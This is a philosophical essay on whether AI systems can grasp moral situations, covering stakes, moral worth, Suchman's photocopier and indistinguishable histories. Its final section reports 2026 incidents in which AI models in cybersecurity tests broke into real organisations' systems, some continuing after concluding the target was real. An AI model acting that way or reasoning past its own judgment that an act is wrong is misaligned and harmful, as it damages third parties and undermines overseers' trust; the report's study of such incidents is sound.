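On the least demanding account, a system has something at stake if it has a goal that it can fail to achieve. An AI agent trying to book an ambulance can fail, notice the failure, and try another number. Some AI agents would therefore already have stakes, and a defender of premise 3 would need another reason for saying that they are not immersed. But this account seems too generous, since a chess program can lose, and nothing is any worse for the program when it does. One could also require that the goal be the system's own, meaning that the system would keep it under pressure and not drop it as soon as someone told it to. That would exclude the chess program. It might include an agent that stubbornly pursued a bad goal, but this is no objection, since people have stakes in bad projects too.

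A more demanding answer is that a system has something at stake only if it has a life to lose. Shakeri writes, "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care." Developers can restart a language model or run a thousand copies of it, so on this answer it has nothing at stake. But they could change that by keeping one copy and deleting the backups, and it would be strange if deleting files were enough to make a system understand what is wrong with breaking a promise. Spivak imagines a model that looks after the servers it runs on and would lose all its weights if it failed. Even then, he says, tracking the servers' condition would not be enough. Their decay would have to *bother* the model, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. He thinks evolution gave animals feelings of this sort because animals that could easily switch them off did not survive. He doesn't know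 how to specify such feelings for a machine, but he expects that someone will eventually build a machine that has them.

Human feelings are easier to switch off than Spivak suggests. A son who finds it painful to visit his mother in a care home can stop the pain by not going, though this changes nothing for her. That is about as close as a person can come to installing the heartbeat machine. Some of what we call caring is refusing to avoid pain this way, so caring must involve more than a susceptibility to being bothered.

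Haugeland had a different kind of loss in mind than Shakeri. His example is a scientist whose theory keeps failing. Ordinary responsibility means working to bring theory and observation into line. A deeper kind means being ready to give up the whole theory, and with it much of what made sense of the scientist's working life. This loss does not require physical decay. If this is the kind of loss that matters, a system would need to rely on an understanding of things, be capable of being led to abandon it, and persist long enough to do both. A chatbot that begins each conversation afresh has little of this. An agent that kept its memory for years might have more, and whether it did would not depend on what it was made of.

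The remaining answer is that having something at stake requires a body. Many people find this natural, because hunger and injury are the clearest cases of things going badly for someone. It rules out language models, but not robots or even cars, which have bodies that can break. People who give this answer therefore usually mean a *living* body, one that has to keep itself going (see "Acting in the world and telling which situation one is in"). This may well be how things first came to matter to anything, but it is less clear that Mrs Hobday's question has to matter to Carol in this way. Carol's survival does not depend on the answer, and she would lose nothing by saying whatever was quickest. The main things at stake in the lounge are Mrs Hobday's peace of mind and her trust, and Carol grasps the situation to the extent that she responds to those. A being with no life of its own to protect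 might be unable to do that, but the reason can't be that it has nothing to lose in the lounge, because Carol has nothing to lose there either.

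## When an output counts as a moral act

Suppose the talking device in the lounge answers Mrs Hobday just as Carol would. It says "He isn't here just now" and asks how she and Ron met, and Mrs Hobday settles. From Carol, that would be a kindness, but it is less clear what to call it when it comes from a device.

Even among people, doing what a good person would do isn't enough to earn moral credit. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He deserves no moral credit for this, so philosophers say his act has no *moral worth*. He still acts, since he sets the price for a reason, and people could blame him if he cheated a child. When a draught shuts a door, nobody has acted. According to the action reading of "cannot grasp", the same is true when an AI produces an output. But some of the best-known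 arguments for this reading compare machines to people who do act, though for bad reasons.

### Weapons that never make a mistake

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. They mean weapons more capable than those of 2015 but still narrow, able to pick out a soldier but not to hold a conversation. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about the paper, explains that their case rests on the demand that whoever makes decisions in war be able to respond to moral reasons, and that someone be answerable for what happens.

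One of their two objections relies on the claim that morality can't be codified. They argue that a machine that has to be programmed therefore can't reproduce moral judgment and will make moral mistakes. This objection has less force against systems that learn from examples, for the reasons given in "Picking out what matters morally".

Purves and colleagues intend their other objection to hold even if the weapon never makes a mistake. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When a state made up mostly of that group invades his country, he enlists, and he kills only enemy soldiers whom the rules of war allow him to kill. A decent soldier might have shot the same people, but most of us would still think there was something wrong with what this man was doing, and with an army that knowingly sent him to do it. They also imagine a sociopath who follows every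 rule but is unmoved by moral considerations, and they think deploying autonomous weapons would be like sending large numbers of such soldiers.

Purves and colleagues reach this conclusion through theories of what it is to act for a reason. On one common theory, a belief and a desire together cause the act. On another, the agent takes some fact to count in favour of the act. They think a machine can't act for a reason in either sense. Even if it fires only at combatants, it never fires *because* the target is a combatant in an unjust attack. Better engineering would reduce its errors but wouldn't give it that reason. They accept that other considerations, such as a large enough drop in civilian deaths, could outweigh the objection, but they say it would still count against using the weapon.

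The argument has an odd consequence, which Purves and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. If engineers gave it sensors so that it spared children and medics, it would face a moral objection that the old mine did not, because it would now choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. Purves and colleagues reply that the improvement might still be worth making. But if the new mine has no reasons at all, it is hard to see in what sense it chooses. The racist soldier is disturbing because he is an agent who kills from his own motives. A machine without motives is more like a bullet, so the reasons that matter are the commander's, and those may be good.

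Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, offers a version of the objection that avoids this difficulty. She argues that handing moral decisions to current AI systems is wrong, however accurate their outputs, because it turns what should have been a moral action into mere behaviour. Her objection is that nobody decides about this particular person for a reason, whether or not the machine has a motive. It also applies outside war. If the care home leaves Mrs Hobday's question to the device, she is comforted that afternoon, but perhaps nobody has performed the act of comforting her.

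That loss seems smaller than the one on the battlefield. People often worry that nobody would be to blame for a machine's crimes. Purves and colleagues mention a corresponding "merit gap", in which nobody would deserve praise if a machine did something admirable. They think this gap matters much less, and the daughter may not mind having no one to thank, but she might mind learning that no person had thought about her mother's question.

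### Reasons and instructions

Carissa Véliz thinks machines cannot act for moral reasons because they do not feel. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) applies the idea to ethics by describing a creature that would give to charity, keep promises and betray its friends as people do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz grants that we can conceive of such a creature but denies that we can coherently conceive of it as a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are like moral zombies in the tasks they have taken over from us.

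In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. The woman's struggle would give a kind neighbour a reason to help, but Véliz says that for the robot it is only an instruction. The robot has no desire to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz holds that a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it, and that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

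The contrast with an instruction is clear if a programmer wrote "if a person is carrying something heavy, offer help". It is less clear if an AI agent was only asked to be useful around the building and identified the woman's difficulty itself. Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. But users now routinely give language models arguments, and the models often change their answers. This doesn't show that the models respond to reasons as such, because bad arguments sometimes change their answers too. Still, the line between persuading and programming is no longer a good test.

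Véliz also makes a bolder claim. The philosopher James Moor distinguished machines that could identify ethical problems and work out solutions for themselves from full ethical agents, which would also have consciousness and free will. Véliz says the two categories are the same, because nothing without sentience will identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If "adequately" means giving suitable answers, this is a prediction, and the experiments on moral sensitivity count against it unless the models they tested were sentient. But Véliz has already allowed that a zombie could behave exactly as we do, so she presumably means more than suitable answers. In that case her argument depends on her claim that understanding what it is to hurt someone requires having felt pain.

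### Huck and Silas

Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing and therefore wrong, but he helps Jim anyway. Many readers give Huck moral credit even though he acts against his own moral beliefs. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, concludes that people can appreciate a moral reason without believing that it is one, and asks what this appreciation consists of.

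Coetsee compares two cousins who see their relative Tybalt punch a man called Benvolio in the eye. Juliet has grown up with a feud and can't say why Tybalt should stop, but Benvolio's pain disturbs her and she tries to stop him. Silas, a psychopath of the kind philosophers use in examples, tries to stop him too. Coetsee changes Silas's psychology to match one theory of appreciation after another.

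Coetsee finds in Dreyfus and Dreyfus the view that good people respond directly to the features that make an act right, without representing them as reasons. But Silas might have a fixation on pain that makes him want to end it, as someone else might have an urge to pop every purple balloon. He would then respond directly to the right feature and still seem to miss the point. He would do no better if evolution happened to give him an internal state that reliably tracks moral reasons. Likewise, a language model could have an internal state that represents cruelty by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard and, on Coetsee's view, be no better placed than Silas.

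The version of Silas who most resembles a language model gets a complete and correct moral theory from an expert. When someone describes a case to him, he works out what he has moral reason to do and believes the answer, but he doesn't feel bound to act on it. He is almost the reverse of Huck, who responds well despite having a terrible moral theory.

According to Coetsee, Juliet and Huck feel called on to act. Just as a young jazz pianist who knows no theory hears one chord as calling for the next, Juliet experiences Benvolio's pain as demanding that she step in. This differs from a compulsion, which only pushes a person to act. The demand also feels independent of what one wants. My reason to take the car to the garage disappears if I give up tomorrow's drive, but my reason to take a lonely neighbour to a baseball game doesn't feel as though it would disappear if I stopped wanting to be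 kind. Coetsee infers that robots cannot be full moral agents unless they are conscious.

Coetsee's case depends on Silas still lacking something when he functions exactly as a moral agent does. In one version, other people's pain makes him itch, and he helps them in order to relieve the itch. This Silas doesn't function as Juliet does, because he would be just as content with an ointment, and she wouldn't. Coetsee also describes a Silas who has all of a moral agent's dispositions from birth but with the wrong feelings attached, such as titillation where others feel admiration. This second Silas would turn down the ointment if it left Benvolio hurt, and would reproach himself for arriving late. It is no longer obvious that he fails to appreciate the reason to help, since he may just experience it strangely.

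Coetsee's qualifications make him harder to exclude. She doesn't require emotion, since she wants to allow for a God without passions or a coldly dutiful Kantian, and she doesn't require the feeling to be present every time. Someone who has once felt the pull of a reason can later represent it without feeling it again, so Carol can be kind on a day when she feels little. The people who wrote a model's training text felt that pull too, but Coetsee's examples are of people drawing on their own past experience, and a model would be drawing on someone else's.

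### Whose problem it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that people who try to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is. He takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita the idea that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone who might be in the same position. He adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it.

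If Carol asked a colleague to add up the tea money, a correct total would be all she needed. She can also ask a colleague whether to keep her promise to Mrs Hobday, but if she later told the daughter "I did what Dawn said", she would have misunderstood whose promise it was. Advice can also depend on the life of the person giving it. A widow who tells another widow "you will laugh again" is offering something that a nineteen-year-old can't offer with the same words. When a chatbot produces the sentence, it isn't drawing on anyone's experience of grief, unless one counts the many people whose sentences it learned from.

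Sparrow's argument identifies something real that a correct output can lack. But it counts more against machines as moral authorities than as moral agents, because the nineteen-year-old is a moral agent who can be kind or cruel to the widow despite having little to draw on. To reach the action reading, the argument also needs the claim that no machine could have a dilemma of its own. A device that had promised to tell Mrs Hobday the truth might seem to have one, but this example assumes that the device can really promise, which is itself an act.

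### Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness

Véliz and Coetsee both hold that moral agency requires consciousness. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that it doesn't. Semler means *phenomenal* consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as how pain feels. She accepts that a moral agent needs *access* consciousness, which means only that information in one part of the system is available to its memory and reasoning.

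1. A moral agent is a genuine source of moral action. It can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does.
2. This takes four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.
3. None of the four requires phenomenal consciousness.
4. So something without phenomenal consciousness could be a moral agent.

Nearly all of the argument is a defense of the third premise. For *intentional action*, Semler follows the standard view that an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A woman packs her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desire is harder, because some theories define it by pleasure. Semler replies that if getting what one wants *causes* pleasure, then the pleasure and the desire are different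 things. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of longing.

On Semler's account, having a *moral concept* means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. A person can know what sandpaper is without having touched any. Pain is the difficult case, but people have a third-person concept of it, which they use whenever someone else is hurt. A being with only this concept would know that those in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that detects colours, who can't grasp why some colours are calming. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people and even why it does, and that it would be absurd to say she has no concept of blue.

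*Responsiveness to reasons* involves several abilities. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against going that way, and be able to change his route because of it. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a person who knows that pain counts against an act may be poor at reading faces. Véliz says that responding to reasons means feeling their pull. Semler agrees that people often feel it, but thinks Véliz has mistaken the usual case for a necessary one. People also follow an argument when they feel no pull or are pulled in the wrong direction.

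Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to characterize *understanding*. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Hills's list does not include feeling. Véliz could object that one needs at least some acquaintance with pain, but Semler asks how that acquaintance would help. Having felt ordinary sadness doesn't let a person understand depression, and people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though nobody knows what its suffering is like.

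Semler admits that these examples don't quite prove her point, because everyone in them is conscious. No known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so she calls her claim partly speculative and says her opponents must now explain what feeling adds. She asks them to consider a zombie that harms someone, knows that it did wrong, explains why, and offers to compensate the victim. It is hard to say why its lack of feelings should excuse it.

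Véliz's last obstacle is *motivation*. She thinks only a being with feelings could care enough to act. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people do good only for the pleasure of it. If some moral acts have other motives, a being that feels no pleasure could have those motives, including a desire for other people to be well.

Semler's reply works well against Purves and colleagues wherever they rely on consciousness. If the problem is that morality can't be codified, it lies in how engineers build machines. If the problem is that machines lack beliefs and desires, they are missing something other than feelings. She also weakens Véliz's argument considerably, because a being that weighed the woman's heavy bags as a consideration and changed its plans would be doing more than obeying an instruction.

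Semler's dispute with Coetsee remains open. Semler describes a nonconscious agent that helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and desires to do what is right. That sounds like the Silas with the expert's theory, and Coetsee mentions a familiar complaint about such motives, that a good person cares about the stranger and not just about being good. Semler can replace the desire with one for the stranger's welfare. Coetsee would then call the agent another lucky Silas, Semler would call it a moral agent, and neither has an argument that the other must accept. Semler also doesn't expect to convince philosophers who tie responsibility to emotions. She partly agrees with Sparrow, because she holds that nonconscious moral agents would be unable to fill some roles in the moral community.

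Even where Semler's argument succeeds, it shows only that artificial moral agents are possible. Her thesis, dated January 2025, also concludes that existing systems, including language models, have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and that they have very little of the moral competence an agent needs. Systems have improved since then, but better answers alone wouldn't change her conclusion. Evidence that a system had something like beliefs and aims might. The experiments on internal representations begin to test for beliefs. Aims are harder to establish, because a system that talks gently out of habit can produce the same record as one that aims to settle Mrs Hobday.

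### An ethics of its own

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) asks when it would be reasonable to say that an AI system had its own ethics and was not just following those of its designers. Lu proposes three conditions, all defined by what the system can do. It must have *moral reasoning*, which includes working out which principles to adopt as well as applying them. It must have *moral intentionality*, meaning it intends to do what those principles require. It must also have *moral reflection*, the ability to find inconsistencies in its principles and revise them. Lu thinks current language models meet none of these conditions, because their makers choose the values and train the models to conform.

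When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed the win to enormous amounts of calculation and evaluation rules written by people. AlphaGo later beat the best Go players with strategies it had developed in training, and professionals began to study its moves. Lu thinks it became natural to credit AlphaGo with insight into the game, although it chose moves by calculating their chances of winning. Similarly, if an AI system handled new moral cases in ways its training didn't dictate, and people learned from it, the best explanation might be that it has its own morality. Scientists don't usually reject a good explanation just because another is conceivable, so the possibility that the system is a perfect mimic wouldn't be enough to reject this one. Brian Cantwell Smith would presumably say that AlphaGo is still only reckoning.

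The analogy is weak in an important way. AlphaGo's surprising moves turned out to be good because they won games, but there is no final score to settle whether a surprising moral verdict is an insight or a mistake. Lu also treats learning from reward as only a mechanism for earning points. This confuses what shaped a system with what the system now aims at, two things distinguished in the previous section.

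Huck is also a problem for Lu. He took his moral principles from the people around him, and when they conflict with what he does for Jim, he concludes that he is wicked instead of revising them. He lacks both the moral reasoning and the moral reflection that Lu requires, yet he is a standard example of someone who deserves moral credit. Lu's conditions therefore suit *owning* an ethical outlook better than acting for a moral reason, which requires less.

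Lu's account offers a reply to Véliz's robot example, because a system that met the conditions would act on principles it had reached and could revise. The system would also have the beginnings of the personal standpoint that Sparrow thinks machines lack, though that standpoint would not come from having lived a life. The account contains no reply to Coetsee, and Lu doesn't attempt one. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency and responsibility require consciousness.

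### What readers' ratings measure

In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues gave a representative sample of 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Before learning that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed. When later asked to identify the machine's evaluations, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass for human, and the researchers suggest that participants may have recognized its evaluations because they seemed too good.

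In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, between advice from GPT-4o and advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But GPT-4o doesn't lead on every task, since its advantage over lay people at picking out relevant features disappeared when Kilov and colleagues used new stories.

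High ratings show that people can make sense of these texts as moral advice. Readers recognise the considerations in them, and the recommendations seem to follow. That is an achievement, and it may be most of what someone wants from advice. If the daughter reads a model's suggestions and decides to tell her mother the truth, the decision is hers, and she can have excellent reasons for it whether or not the model had any.

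But the ratings can't show that the writer acted for a reason. Carol can say "He isn't here just now" to comfort Mrs Hobday or to get past her to the kitchen, and people who read only the words would have to give both the same score. A rating that can't distinguish Carol's kindness from her evasion also can't distinguish either of them from an output that is nobody's act. Participants who call a passage "virtuous" are imagining the sort of person who would write it, as they would if someone had copied the passage out of a book.

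We can learn a device's reasons for an answer only by seeing what it does when those reasons change. The care home could tell the device, in a routine note, that its usual answer has begun to frighten Mrs Hobday. This is Anscombe's check, and Carol passed it when she was comforting Mrs Hobday. A device that kept giving the same answer would fail, however highly readers had rated that answer. A device that found another way to settle her, across many such changes, would be giving its answers because of what they do for her, in the sense that Semler and Lu require. Coetsee would still want to know whether Mrs Hobday's distress had ever seemed to the device to call for a response.

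## Acting in the world and telling which situation one is in

Unless somebody put it in a note, the device in Mrs Hobday's lounge would not learn that its usual answer frightened her. An AI agent can often find such things out for itself, because it acts, receives the result and acts again. It also changes the situation it is in, as when the city's payments agent blocks a transfer and a contractor goes unpaid. This makes premise 3, that AI systems represent situations without being immersed in them, harder to defend. But feedback helps an agent grasp its situation only if misreading the situation would produce different feedback.

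### The photocopier

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes filming people as they used a large photocopier for the first time. Users answered questions about the job they wanted, and the copier's computerised "expert help system" selected a plan and displayed its instructions one at a time. Sensors registered changes such as a cover closing, and the system treated these changes as steps in the plan. Some users worked in pairs, and their conversation let Suchman follow their reasoning.

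She arranged her transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reason for the display. Most of what was needed to understand the users' behaviour was in the first column, so the machine detected only traces of what they were doing.

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, so they first had to copy it to make a loose master. They did this, found that the final copies had their pages in the wrong order, and tried again. They considered the master done. But they had told the system that their document was bound, and it kept no record of the previous attempt, so it displayed the instructions for copying a bound document again. One of them expected it to move on once it realised what they had done. The other opened and shut part of the machine, hoping to fool it.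 Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had opened and shut the right cover. In the end they went back to the beginning and changed their answer to say that the document was no longer bound.

The machine could also seem more perceptive than it was. Another user read that she needed the "Bound Document Aid" and was starting to ask where it was when the machine displayed a picture of it. The picture would have appeared then anyway, because the machine had finished setting its control panel.

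Years later, in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman said that the system couldn't follow people just by assuming a plan, because it had too little access to what they were doing. A current AI agent with a microphone could have heard the pair say that they had already made their master, which would remove much of the difficulty. But extra sensors don't address Suchman's other point, that people misread one another all the time in conversation and cope by noticing and correcting their mistakes. In a careers interview that she cites, a counsellor went through a student's completed courses and then started on his current ones in much the same way. When the counsellor said "English 101?", the student's expression changed but he didn't answer. The counsellor added that this was a course the student was taking now, and the student nodded. The copier's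 users had no comparable way to signal a misunderstanding to the machine.

### Robots without a central model

Early robots built an internal description of their surroundings, used it to plan a route and then moved, but the description was out of date as soon as someone moved a chair. In 1986, Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed that a robot should keep checking its sensors rather than rely on a stored description, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Dreyfus considered this an important advance. A review of Michael Wheeler's *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* gives a natural example of the same strategy. Ants find their way without a full map by leaving chemical markers on the ground, so they need to remember less of the route.

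A robot without a central model can still have representations. When a robot drives into a glass door that its sensor failed to register, it is guided by an internal state that stands for a clear path and is wrong. By the definition used here, that state is a representation, though a very simple one. Brooks's robots meet part of the definition of immersion, since they respond to what is in front of them without first describing it, whereas today's language-model agents often write out a description and a plan before they act. But responding without a description is not enough for immersion. If it were, a robot that swerved round a chair would be more immersed than an agent that had spent an hour investigating a suspicious payment.

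Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. They never had to solve the relevance problem, because their builders had already decided what could be relevant. Dreyfus also rejected the idea that small improvements to an insect-like robot are steps towards human intelligence, repeating his brother's joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards flying to the moon. Brooks and Daniel Dennett later worked on a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects and look after itself. According to Dreyfus, the project met none of its goals, and Cog ended up in a museum.

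Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi used what Agre called *deictic representations*, which pick out a thing by its role in what the agent is doing, such as "the block I am about to kick". A conventional program might instead have stored the position of block 27. Different blocks could fill the same role at different times, and Pengi would treat them all alike.

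This is an efficient way to play a game, and it captures something of how Heidegger's carpenter relates to a hammer, but it would be a poor way to keep promises. A care assistant who represented Mrs Hobday only as "the resident who is asking me something" would treat her just like the next resident who asked. Carol made her promise to Mrs Hobday in particular, and she has to recognise her as the same woman three years later, when both of them are doing something different. Tying representations to current activity can help an agent act quickly, but it can also cut the agent off from the history that makes an act a betrayal. Dreyfus also objected that Pengi followed a rule when a block came close, that it learned nothing, and that its designers, like those of Brooks's robots, had fixed everything that could matter.

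### Dreyfus and Wheeler on changing situations

Dreyfus thought that Walter Freeman's research on rabbits showed how a brain might respond to what is relevant without searching a store of separate facts. In Freeman's model, activity in the smell centre settles into one of several stable patterns, as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it starts in. Each class of smell that matters to the rabbit has its own bowl. Learning a new smell slightly changes the shape of all the other bowls, so the rabbit's past experience affects how it responds.

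A language model is like this during training, when each example adjusts numbers that the model uses for everything else, so it has no separate compartment for each fact. But in ordinary use those numbers stay the same. An agent can avoid repeating a mistake if it receives a record of the mistake as input, whereas Freeman's rabbit would itself have changed. Freeman had also programmed his model on a computer. Dreyfus raised no objection to that in principle, but he objected that such a program would lack a body with needs like ours.

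Wheeler agreed with much of this, but in his book he defended *action-oriented* representations, which are specific to a task and a point of view. A driver's brain might represent a car as something closing in from the left, without including it in a map of the road. Dreyfus answered that any stock of representations brings the relevance problem back, because something has to select the right one. Salay argues in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* that his case counts only against models of cognition without a body, not against representation as such.

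In his reply, *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes the problem as explaining how a nonmagical system can be sensitive to what is relevant in a context. He separates staying sensitive within a context from switching between contexts. Within a context, he thinks the basic mechanism is a set of special-purpose links between an agent and its surroundings. He thinks processes in which many components continually influence one another play a larger role in switching. Dreyfus thought such processes explained both.

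Switching between contexts matters more for moral situations. Carol has to notice that this afternoon's question is no longer the usual one. Dreyfus accepted that the frame problem returns when the context changes, and he answered it with Merleau-Ponty's suggestion that other situations that were relevant in the past stay at the edge of a person's experience and can draw their attention. This is plausible for a nurse who half-hears a change in a patient's breathing while filling in a chart. It explains much less about how anyone notices a change to a kind of situation they have never been in.

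### A living body

Varela and other enactivists have a different reason for doubting that robots or AI agents are immersed in anything. In one of their standard examples, a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar. Sugar is a molecule like any other, but it is good for the bacterium, which builds and repairs itself from what it takes in. Enactivists conclude that only a self-maintaining living body has a meaningful world, so a robot's surroundings are meaningful to the people who built it but not to the robot.

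A robot that returns to its charger before the battery runs out does not make its own motors out of the electricity, so it is not a counterexample. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo has added that an organism must not only maintain itself but also monitor how close it is to breaking down and adjust. Otherwise it could only be alive or dead, and nothing could be going badly for it.

The enactivist requirement is weaker than Dreyfus's, since he wanted a body much like a human one and even a bacterium has the kind of body enactivists require. It therefore takes us no further towards morality than Freeman's rabbit did, because a bacterium has no idea what a promise is. Enactivists can reply that life is the foundation and social life adds the rest, but they then have to explain why the rest could not exist without that foundation. The fact that it has always developed from living things does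 not explain this. Carol's case makes it harder to explain, because the facts that matter to what she has at stake in the lounge are hardly ever about her survival (see "Reward and having something at stake").

The enactivist claim is easier to assess if it yields a prediction. One possibility is that a system whose goals come from people will keep pursuing them after they stop making sense, because it has no needs that would alert it to the change. The copier did this. Whether every such system must do so is a factual question, and the agents of 2026 provide some evidence on it.

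### When two situations give the same inputs

Whatever an agent is made of, there is a limit on how well it can tell situations apart. Call everything it has received and done so far its *history*,

$$h = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an input and each $a$ is an act. Its policy $\pi$ gives each possible next act a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, which depends on nothing outside $h$. Suppose that situations $A$ and $B$ produce exactly the same history, that the only right act in $A$ is $a$, and that the only right act in $B$ is a different one, $b$. The agent cannot do both, so

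$$\pi(a \mid h) + \pi(b \mid h) \leq 1.$$

An agent that always does the same thing therefore fails in at least one of the situations. Choosing at random only spreads the failures between them. If $A$ occurs a fraction $p$ of the time and $B$ the rest, the agent acts rightly at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ of the time.

One of Suchman's pairs came close to this case. They had asked for five copies, and the machine had produced a single sheet, the first page of the master. They thought that something had gone wrong, and one asked, "What do we do then?" The machine's sensors would have registered the same thing from users who understood what the sheet was. The puzzled pair needed an explanation, while other users needed the next instruction. If four users in five had understood, a machine that had to show one or the other could have been right at most 80 per cent of the time, however clever its program.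 (The pair who had already made their master are a different case. The machine could have kept a record of the first attempt, so it failed partly because it threw information away.)

The limit applies only if no single act is right in both situations. The copier could have served everyone by displaying a message that this sheet was the first page of the master and that the five copies would come later, and then displaying the next instruction. An agent can also make the two histories differ by asking a question, looking again or waiting, as the counsellor did almost without trying.

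People can face the same problem. Imagine an agency worker who covers Carol's shift at short notice. In one version of the afternoon, the manager has promised Mrs Hobday, on behalf of all the staff, that they will tell her the truth about Ron. In the other, there is no promise. Suppose that the promise ought to be kept, even though nobody wrote it down and Mrs Hobday has forgotten it. The worker is as immersed in the situation as anybody could be on a first afternoon, but she sees, hears and feels exactly the same things in both versions. If she comforts Mrs Hobday when there is no promise, she will also comfort her when there is one, and break the home's promise without knowing it.

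A follower of Heidegger may object that this treats the worker as a mind with access only to its inputs, when she is really in the room and in direct contact with the things around her. The objection may be right, but contact with a situation cannot help her choose if it has no effect on anything that reaches her, including her feelings and moods. It can still affect what she has done. As premise 1 implies, her answer breaks a promise in only one of the two versions, and she has no way of finding out which version she is in.

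### What immersion could add

If immersion helps people grasp moral situations, it must give them more information, help them better use the information they have, or contribute something other than information. Different evidence would support each explanation.

If being present helps by supplying more information, then AI systems should make fewer mistakes as they get access to voices, faces and a record of the past, and people should make similar mistakes when they lose that access. Suchman reviews studies of a similar question, in which experts taught apprentices to assemble a simple device, such as a toy water pump, either face to face or through a more limited channel. In one study, whether the instructions were spoken or written mattered less than whether the two people could respond to each other. Face to face, the instructors gave short descriptions and watched for signs of trouble,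 while on the telephone they listened for them. This suggests that being able to get more information can partly make up for not being in the room, though assembling a pump is not a moral task.

The second possibility is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind. To support it, researchers would have to show that people still do better than extensively trained machines when both get the same inputs. They would also have to show that immersion explains the difference, for example by comparing nurses who learned from patients with equally knowledgeable people who learned from case notes. In the text-based tests of moral sensitivity, people and models read the same short stories, and the differences between them were modest. This is some evidence against a large human advantage, but the stories left out most of what a nurse would notice.

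Immersion might instead contribute something that doesn't affect behaviour, so that two agents could respond identically to every possible history while only one grasped its situation. Coetsee's view that appreciating a reason involves experiencing it as a demand could support this position, but behavioural experiments couldn't. Anyone who takes this position therefore can't cite the mistakes of AI agents as evidence for it.

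The first possibility does point to a real difference between people and current agents. Nearly everything that reaches a language-model agent is text or images on a computer, and whoever controls the computer can produce all of it. An email from a frightened employee and a tester's imitation of one may be identical. Faking a whole day of a person's life would be much harder, since it would take actors and sets. People also can't tell apart two situations that give them identical histories, but far fewer pairs of situations do.

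### The breaches of 2026

An agent can therefore easily be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when its models mistook a real situation for a test. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that ran the exercises with it.

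Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that, in six of them, models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Anthropic, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. The evidence for what the models believed about their surroundings comes mainly from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

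| Model | Evidence that the target was real | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It could not reach the fictional company, but a real one with the same name was online | In every run, that the system was real; in two, that it must still be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It could use public services, its connections had genuine security certificates, and the date was current | At first, that the act would be wrong on the real internet; then, that this was a simulation | Continued |
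| Internal research model, one run | A computer it had broken into belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise | At first, that everything was simulated; later, that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 had the strangest reasoning. It wrote that what it was considering would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then took certificates it didn't recognise as a sign of a simulation, and treated the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. When automated scanners at a real security company later responded to what it had done, it took them for scripted characters.

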